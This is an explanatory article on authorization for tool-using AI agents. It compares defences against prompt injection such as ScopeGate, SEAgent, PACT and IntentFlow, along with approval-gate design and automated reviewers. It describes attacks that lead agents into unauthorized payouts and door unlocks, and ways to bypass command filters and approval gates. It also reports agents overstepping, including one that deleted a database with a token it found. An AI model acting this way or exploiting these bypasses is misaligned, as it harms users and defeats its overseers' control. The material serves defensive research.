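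The attack's wording strongly affected how often models attempted unauthorized calls. GLM-4.7 attempted 28% of them when the request was crude and 100% when it seemed to belong to the task. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%. But in a separate payment scenario, also in Spanish, Latam-GPT attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. A low rate on one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

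### The smart lock and the path to it

Some calls have no suspicious value to check. A call to unlock the front door looks the same whether the owner or a stranger prompted it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates this in a system where agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a third-party web browser app whose search agent has hidden instructions. When the user searches, the search agent, which has no access to the lock, asks the other agents to unlock the front door, and the smart-lock agent does so.

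The attack also worked when the search agent was not malicious but had read text planted on a web page. It succeeded on two other multi-agent systems as well.

Their defence, SEAgent, uses *mandatory access control*, in which rules apply to the whole system and the agents cannot change them. SEAgent labels agents as trusted or unverified, and labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. As the agents work, it draws a graph of which agent or tool has passed information to which. One rule covers the malicious search agent:

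deny if unverified agent → … → tool with more than low sensitivity

The dots stand for anything in between. Before the door unlocks, SEAgent finds the path

search agent (unverified) → smart-lock agent → unlock door (high sensitivity)

and blocks the call. The honest search agent would be labelled as trusted, so this rule would not apply to it. But another rule blocks sensitive changes and actions that follow from unfiltered outside content, which should cover the planted web page.

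SEAgent's default rules ignore argument values, although a company can add rules that check them. ScopeGate checks the values but not the path that led to the call. Each can therefore miss attacks that the other would catch.

### What the rules cost in usefulness

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, either. The only evidence on how SEAgent handles attacks between agents is the smart-lock case, because the researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks.

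The researchers also measured usefulness on another benchmark, API-Bank. In a simplified version, where each task was a single request, SEAgent performed about as well as an unprotected agent but wrongly blocked two tasks. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so attackers could plant text there that SEAgent would treat as trusted.

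In the original version, which uses multi-turn conversations, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which the researchers call a modest difference. For tasks that needed two tools, it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. SEAgent's memory component was active in this version, so the rules may not have caused the whole drop. SEAgent did well on a multi-agent benchmark, but the researchers had switched off the rules for that test, so the result doesn't show how the rules affect performance.

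Because the attack tests and the usefulness tests used different benchmarks, it's unclear how much legitimate work the rules would block on AgentDojo. They could block some ordinary requests. For example, if a user asks an agent to look up the time of sunset online and lock the door then, the lock command depends on outside content, so SEAgent would probably block it.

SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, whereas ScopeGate refuses any call that its policy does not allow. SEAgent's approach is easier to install, because nobody has to list every permitted action first. But it departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults, so an attack that no rule forbids will succeed.

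### Tracking where each value came from

A rule that applies to the whole call can be too coarse when outside text should influence one part of the call but not another. Suppose a payroll manager asks an agent to summarise a job application and email the summary to the HR director. The application should influence the body of the email but not the choice of recipient.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, describe a monitor called PACT that uses provenance tracking to make this distinction. PACT ranks sources by trust:

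trusted constants > the user > tool output > external content

A value made from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one. PACT also gives each argument a role, and each role has a minimum trust level. A call may go ahead only if

trust(value) ≥ minimum trust for the argument's role

holds for every argument. In the payroll example, the checks would come out like this:

| Argument | Role | Source | Result |
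|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient: HR director | Target | Manager's request | Allowed |
| Body: summary | Content | Applicant's letter | Allowed |
| Recipient: applicant | Target | Applicant's letter | Blocked |

This helps when an attacker plants text for a privileged user to open. The manager is allowed to read every salary and send email to anyone, so checking her permissions would not stop the agent from sending salaries to the applicant. PACT would block the email because the address came from his letter. A monitor that makes one decision for the whole call must either block the legitimate email or risk allowing the malicious one, since both contain material from the letter.

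The record of sources also has to carry over from one step to the next. Otherwise an agent could copy the applicant's address into a note, read the note later and treat it as the company's own data. Removing this part of PACT in a controlled test reduced security from 100% to 80%.

Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks. They compared it with CaMeL, a defence that keeps the model that plans the work separate from the model that reads untrusted text. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the three strongest models:

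| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Successful attacks, no defence | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 30 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen-max | 45 | 29 | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45 | 28 | 41 | 1 | 0 |

CaMeL also stopped every attack, but PACT completed more tasks. However, few attacks succeeded even without a defence. With PACT, Qwen-max blocked one more attack but completed eight fewer ordinary tasks than with no defence. For two weaker models, the paper's table gives 100% security but its text gives 96.3%, a difference of one attack.

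PACT's decisions depend on accurate information about roles and sources. It made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios when given the correct roles and sources. For 20 real MCP tools, it had to infer them, and it identified 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources correctly.

PACT also tracks the values in a call, but not the model's decision to make the call. If the applicant's letter leads the agent to delete a record that the manager had named, every value in the call still comes from the manager. Rajani and colleagues would call this implicit influence, and Fan and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope.

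Sometimes a user wants outside text to supply a sensitive value. In another test in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. An attacker had planted a different ID in the message, and CaMeL gave the attacker access. PACT's basic rule would probably refuse any ID from the message, including the daughter's real one. PACT can make an exception if a trusted procedure confirms the value, for example by checking the ID against a list of family members, but somebody has to set up that procedure.

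In uncertain cases, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) allows known values from trusted sources and sends the rest to a language model, which compares the proposed call with the user's request. This may prevent some unnecessary refusals, but the decision again depends on a model.

### When a trusted source supplies the wrong value

A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a report to her manager, and the agent might pick the legal team's address from the company directory. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 such cases. A check based only on each value's source allowed all 50.

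Their program, IntentFlow, also compares sensitive values with a record of what the user asked for. It blocked all 50 calls and allowed 50 legitimate ones. On a larger set of 200 attacks, 101 succeeded against provenance checks alone and 24 against IntentFlow. All 24 changed content that IntentFlow lets outside material influence, such as email subjects or file text. An attacker could therefore still get a phishing message to a recipient the user had chosen.

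The conditions were favourable because the tasks were artificial, and the researchers supplied the correct record of each user's request and labelled the sensitive arguments. When IntentFlow had to identify sensitive arguments itself for unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of them. In a separate test on network addresses, some of which it could not match to the request, it completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

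### Who writes the policy

ScopeGate's example policy is short because the merchant has only one verified account. A support agent may have to send refunds to thousands of customers. If the verified list contains all of their accounts, an attacker who is also a customer will be on it. The shop needs a rule that links each refund to its order:

account = the account that paid for the order

amount ≤ amount paid − amount already refunded

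Someone who knows the business has to write this rule, and the check needs reliable access to the order records. A different tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses, will need different rules.

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or before the agent starts work. If a model read incoming invoices and added new suppliers' accounts to the verified list, an attacker could plant text in an invoice to get an account onto the list, and ScopeGate would approve a payment to it.

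The other projects are less strict. For SEAgent, a model labeled the API-Bank tools and researchers then checked the labels by hand. PACT assigns roles automatically, and IntentFlow uses a small model to record what the user wants. The risk depends largely on what the model reads. IntentFlow's model reads the user's request but not the retrieved documents, so text planted in a document cannot influence it, though it may still misunderstand the request. A model that labels tools has to rely on descriptions written by the tools' suppliers, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a malicious supplier can write a misleading one. Having a person check the labels once seems a workable compromise for tools that rarely change, but checking a new record of what the user wants for every request would take much more effort.

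### Permitted programs that run other programs

Coding agents often have a tool for running commands, and a common precaution is to list the programs they may run. This fails if a program on the list can start others. A program that runs scripts, for example, can do whatever the script contains, and the agent may be able to write the script. The list's real effect is therefore

effective authority = everything the listed programs can do + everything done by any program they can start

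which may be far more than its author intended. Pillar Security got past the command filter in one of Google's workflows in much this way.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a check placed directly in front of a tool cannot detect hidden side effects. An isolated environment helps because its limits on files and network access also apply to any program that a permitted program starts. But it cannot be used to determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. According to the review, a check close to the model generally has more information about the task, while a check close to the data is harder to bypass. The review recommends using several checks in different places.

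### Allowed calls that add up to a forbidden result

Even if every call is checked correctly, the calls can do harm together. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each payment separately. An agent that makes 25 payouts of $400, each with a new idempotency key, pays out $10,000 without exceeding the $500 limit. A running total would prevent this:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ daily limit

Here a₁ to aₙ are the day's payments. If several agents can pay, they must share one total. Three agents with separate totals could together spend three times the limit.

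Information is harder to count. Suppose an HR agent may give out average salaries but not individual ones. An employee learns that the average in a team of ten is $50,000, and that the average for the nine people other than Ben is $48,000. Ben's salary is then

10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = $68,000

The rules allowed both answers. The agent could refuse questions about groups that differ by one person, but the employee might then have a colleague ask one of the questions, or combine one answer with a figure from another source.

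A sequence of tool calls can also be dangerous when each call is harmless alone. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to send email, but doing one after the other could leak the file. SEAgent has a rule that blocks its email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The same rule would stop an HR director from using the agent to email an employee's salary statement to that employee.

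A better rule would allow only the combinations the user's task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information in this way. It concludes that such violations are "invisible to per-call authorization" and that companies can detect them only afterwards, in their logs.

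## Designing an approval step for writes, and its limits

Fixed rules cannot settle every write, because sometimes only a person knows whether the write is wanted. A company can handle such cases with an *approval gate*, which holds an action until an authorized person, or a separate authorized system, approves it. In an example from ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an agent that processes invoices may read documents and update certain fields, but a change to a supplier's bank details should wait for approval. One wrong account number could misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

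### From the proposed write to its effect

Suppose the agent proposes a new account number for a paper supplier. The gate is a separate program, and only the gate has a credential for changing bank details. The write then goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the gate a tool call with the supplier's name and the new account number.
2. The gate stores the call and finds that company policy requires approval.
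3. The gate asks the finance manager, using a channel that the agent can't write to.
4. She sees the supplier, the old account number and the new one. The gate generates this display from the stored call and the current record.
5. She approves, and her phone signs a record that identifies this exact call and carries an expiry time.
6. The gate checks the record, marks it as used and carries out the stored call.

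Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gate that works much like this. To tie the approval to the call, it uses a hash, a function H that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can practically find two texts with the same fingerprint, so changing one digit of the account number produces a different one. The gate acts only if

H(call to execute) = H(call approved)

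and the approval is unused and still valid. European payment rules contain a similar idea. The code that a customer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

Each part of the design prevents a different failure:

| Missing part | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| An approver separate from the agent | The agent approves its own write |
| A display generated from the stored call | The manager reads "fix a typo" and approves a new bank account |
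| A link to the exact arguments | She approves one account number and the agent submits another |
| An expiry time | The agent uses a forgotten approval months later |
| Single use | A retry sends the same payment twice |
| A gate that the agent can't bypass | The agent changes the record directly, and nobody sees a request |

Common toolkits lack several of these parts by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop. In eight, they could test whether an approval was tied to the call's arguments. In four of those eight, the arguments could change between approval and execution. A fifth prevented this unless somebody could write to its stored sessions. In five runtimes, somebody could use an approval twice by restoring the run to an earlier state. A careful development team can close several of these gaps if it knows about them.

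An expiry time doesn't help if the facts change before the approval expires, so *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the current state of the task. If a manager approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer authorizes the payment. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorization rules, treats an approval as used even if the tool reports an error. The user then has to approve again, but a reusable approval would let the agent pay twice if a payment service reported an error after sending the money.

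### Who approves, and where the gate sits

If the agent can produce an approval, so can anyone who controls the agent. Kodathala and colleagues compare this with two-factor login, where the second factor helps only if someone who steals the first can't also get the second. They cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study, in which researchers play the attackers. An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, and the outsider who had requested the reset confirmed it twice.

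The approver may also need to be someone other than the person who started the task. Otherwise an impostor can confirm their own request, as in the ServiceNow impersonation case. The gate in the example therefore requires the manager's approval even if a finance clerk started the task.

The gate's position matters as much as the choice of approver. If the supplier database accepts the agent's own credential for changes to bank details, the agent can skip the gate. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in a file, so a confirmation prompt in the agent's own software might never have appeared. The supplier database must accept changes to bank details only from the gate.

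This makes the gate a deputy, because it has a permission that the agent lacks and acts at the agent's request. If it acted on that request alone, it would be a confused deputy by Siu and colleagues' condition, with the agent in place of the user. The manager's approval supplies the missing permission, so the gate has to check that the approval came from her and covers this call.

The agent must not be able to write the approval record either, or it could forge one, as Lisichkin showed with the review trail in Google's ADK repository. According to Kodathala and colleagues, none of the ten runtimes produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes usually store an approval as an unsigned yes-or-no value in the run's saved state.

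In the experiments, asking for approval on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over asking on a trusted display on the agent's own machine. The phone should matter more if an attacker controls that machine, because the attacker could then also control the display.

### What the approver sees

An agent's description of a write can mislead the person approving it. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse a request to email a report. The email would also have gone to a hidden recipient, which the agent's description left out. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a display generated from the call. No people took part, so this shows which information an approver needs but not how closely a person would read it.

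Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, apply the same principle to agents that use a web browser. Their display takes the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears outside the web page, where the page can't alter it. The browser checks the action again just before submitting. In 24 scenarios with simulated users, attacks that had succeeded at least 68% of the time with each model no longer succeeded. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks.

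Even when an approval prompt shows a call accurately, the user may not be able to tell that it breaks their instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. To spot the violation, the user has to know how the agent made the report.

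Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
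| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing that information could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

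### Six ways to arrange approval

| Arrangement | What the approver decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm each call | Whether one call may run | Many interruptions |
| Approve a plan | Whether the agent may start on a list of steps | The plan lacks values the agent has yet to look up |
| Preview, then apply | Whether the resulting changes are right | Some systems can't show a result in advance |
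| Two-person approval | Whether one call may run, with two people deciding | Twice the work, and one person may rely on the other |
| Delay with undo | Whether to stop a write that will otherwise go ahead | Somebody has to notice in time |
| Automated review | Nothing, unless the reviewing program passes the call on | The program may misjudge a call |

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and people seem to take it more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of the plan rejections probably reflect disagreement about how to do the work rather than safety concerns. A plan to "refund everyone affected by Tuesday's outage" also contains no account numbers, because the agent hasn't looked them up yet, so something still has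 to check each refund.

Previews help most when a short command has a large effect. A request to delete inactive customers looks the same whether it would remove 140 records or 14,000, but a preview shows the number. If the data changes before the agent applies the write, the preview is out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* deals with this by tying the approval to the state of the data and comparing the observed changes with the approved ones.

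The benefit of a second approver depends on how independent the two people are. If each approved 55% of unsafe requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the short description, and they judged independently, both would approve

0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30%

That is about as good as one person with a full log. But a second approver who sees that a colleague has already approved the write may not check it carefully, and then the rate stays closer to 55%.

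With a delay, like the 48 hours that Railway now imposes on deletions, an action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests a shorter version for reversible actions, with a brief countdown during which the user can cancel and an undo option afterwards. This suits a calendar entry, where a mistake does little harm before somebody corrects it, but not a bank transfer, because the countdown may run out while the user is away.

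Most users don't get to choose among all six. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control much.

### What approval costs

Suppose a company's agents make 400 writes a day and a person takes 20 seconds to approve each one:

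400 × 20 s = 8,000 s ≈ 2 hours 13 minutes

If 5% of the writes are irreversible and only those need approval, the total falls to

20 × 20 s = 400 s = 6 minutes 40 seconds

Twenty seconds is slightly longer than people in Hossain and colleagues' study needed for the short description. They needed 33 seconds for the best display. At that rate, approving every write would take about 3 hours 40 minutes, which few companies would accept, while approving only the irreversible writes would take a manageable 11 minutes or so. Requiring approval for fewer writes therefore leaves time to show people more about each one.

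The saving assumes that something has correctly sorted the 400 writes before anyone sees them. If the sorter misses a share m of the irreversible writes and wrongly holds back a share f of the others, then each day

irreversible writes without approval = 20 × m

approvals = 20 × (1 − m) + 380 × f

Yan tested a language model that sorts tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. At these rates, people would handle about 32 approvals a day, which would take 11 minutes at 20 seconds each, but nearly three irreversible writes a day would go through without review.

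Yan's test deliberately included difficult tools, so a real sorter might do better. But the test classified tools rather than individual calls, and one tool can make both harmless and harmful writes. A fixed rule that holds every deletion is more predictable, but it would miss a write with the wrong delivery address. Holding any write that the sorter doesn't recognise is safer and requires a few more approvals.

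### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates aren't proof that people are careless.

Anthropic published a more informative experiment with the August figure. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what the study measured. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

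Anthropic used these results to justify switching its customers to automated review, and its testers had no code of their own to lose. In Hossain and colleagues' study, even the volunteers who saw only a short description rejected 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the testers' rate. But those volunteers had nothing to do except judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one unsafe request among many safe ones, which is closer to how people normally use an agent.

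In Yan's study of everyday tasks, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants who had to approve or reject each action separately spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40% of the excessive ones.

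Another group first set standing rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked less than the group without rules. Yan concludes that "ask" is a compromise that favors approval, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to agree. Some participants may have liked what the agent offered. Among those who decided on every action separately, 88% accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let the agent read private messages.

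In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt didn't explain what the command would do in 31. Because the study collected only failures, it can't show how often careful review prevented one.

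### Handing low-risk calls to an automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with automatic sorting. Read-only tools run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately because the user can normally reverse them with version control. Most other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the user authorized the action.

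The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could influence its decisions, or tool results, where planted text would usually appear. If it blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

In Anthropic's first published tests, the full classifier had these error rates:

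| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of Claude overstepping | Dangerous calls allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 5.7% |

The middle figure is the most relevant to unwanted writes, but it reflects only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

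In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, so this kind of human review would have added almost nothing.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an independent test by Machine Heart, reports a much worse result. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about managing servers and software. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Skipping them is a mistake, because an edit inside the project folder can change how a live system behaves. The two results are compatible, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than one the user might have wanted.

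Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier post, it describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on important infrastructure. That advice depends on careful review, which most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't do.

### A person for every irreversible action, or fewer permissions?

Fewer companies are requiring human review before agents take high-risk actions. JumpCloud, an identity and access management vendor, surveyed 800 IT leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reported in July that 25% of organizations required this review, down from 40% six months earlier. The share that let agents take such actions with no human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. Automated review after the fact was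 the most common arrangement, at 44%, but it can only detect damage such as a deleted database, not reverse it.

JumpCloud benefits from alarm about these figures. Krishna doesn't say whether the same organizations answered both times, and her description of high-risk actions covers anything an agent does directly in a critical database or a communication platform, including writes that are easy to reverse. Some companies may have stopped reviewing only those easily reversed writes, which would be sensible.

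Kevin Surace, chief executive of TokenCore, told Global Security Mag that "only an authenticated human can approve an irreversible or high consequence action". He wants a fingerprint on a trusted device and rejects approval by popup, email or another agent. The best argument for requiring a person is that they may know something no program can look up, such as that the paper supplier hasn't changed banks. Someone also has to be accountable for a loss that can't be reversed. However, although a fingerprint proves who approved a change, it doesn't prove that the person read it.

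The opposing view is that people who get frequent prompts learn to approve them by habit, so a company gains more by removing permissions. If the invoice agent can't request changes to bank details, nobody has to notice a bad request, and the finance team can make the few genuine changes by hand. This protection fails when the agent's job requires the dangerous write, as it does for an agent that pays invoices.

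The evidence favours removing permissions first and keeping human approval for the irreversible writes that remain. Showing fewer prompts will not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The information the approver sees seems to matter more. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people rejected 45% of unsafe requests when shown a short description and 76% when shown the best display. Nobody has yet tested whether someone who sees 20 well-explained requests a day, almost all of them harmless, would still read them after a month.
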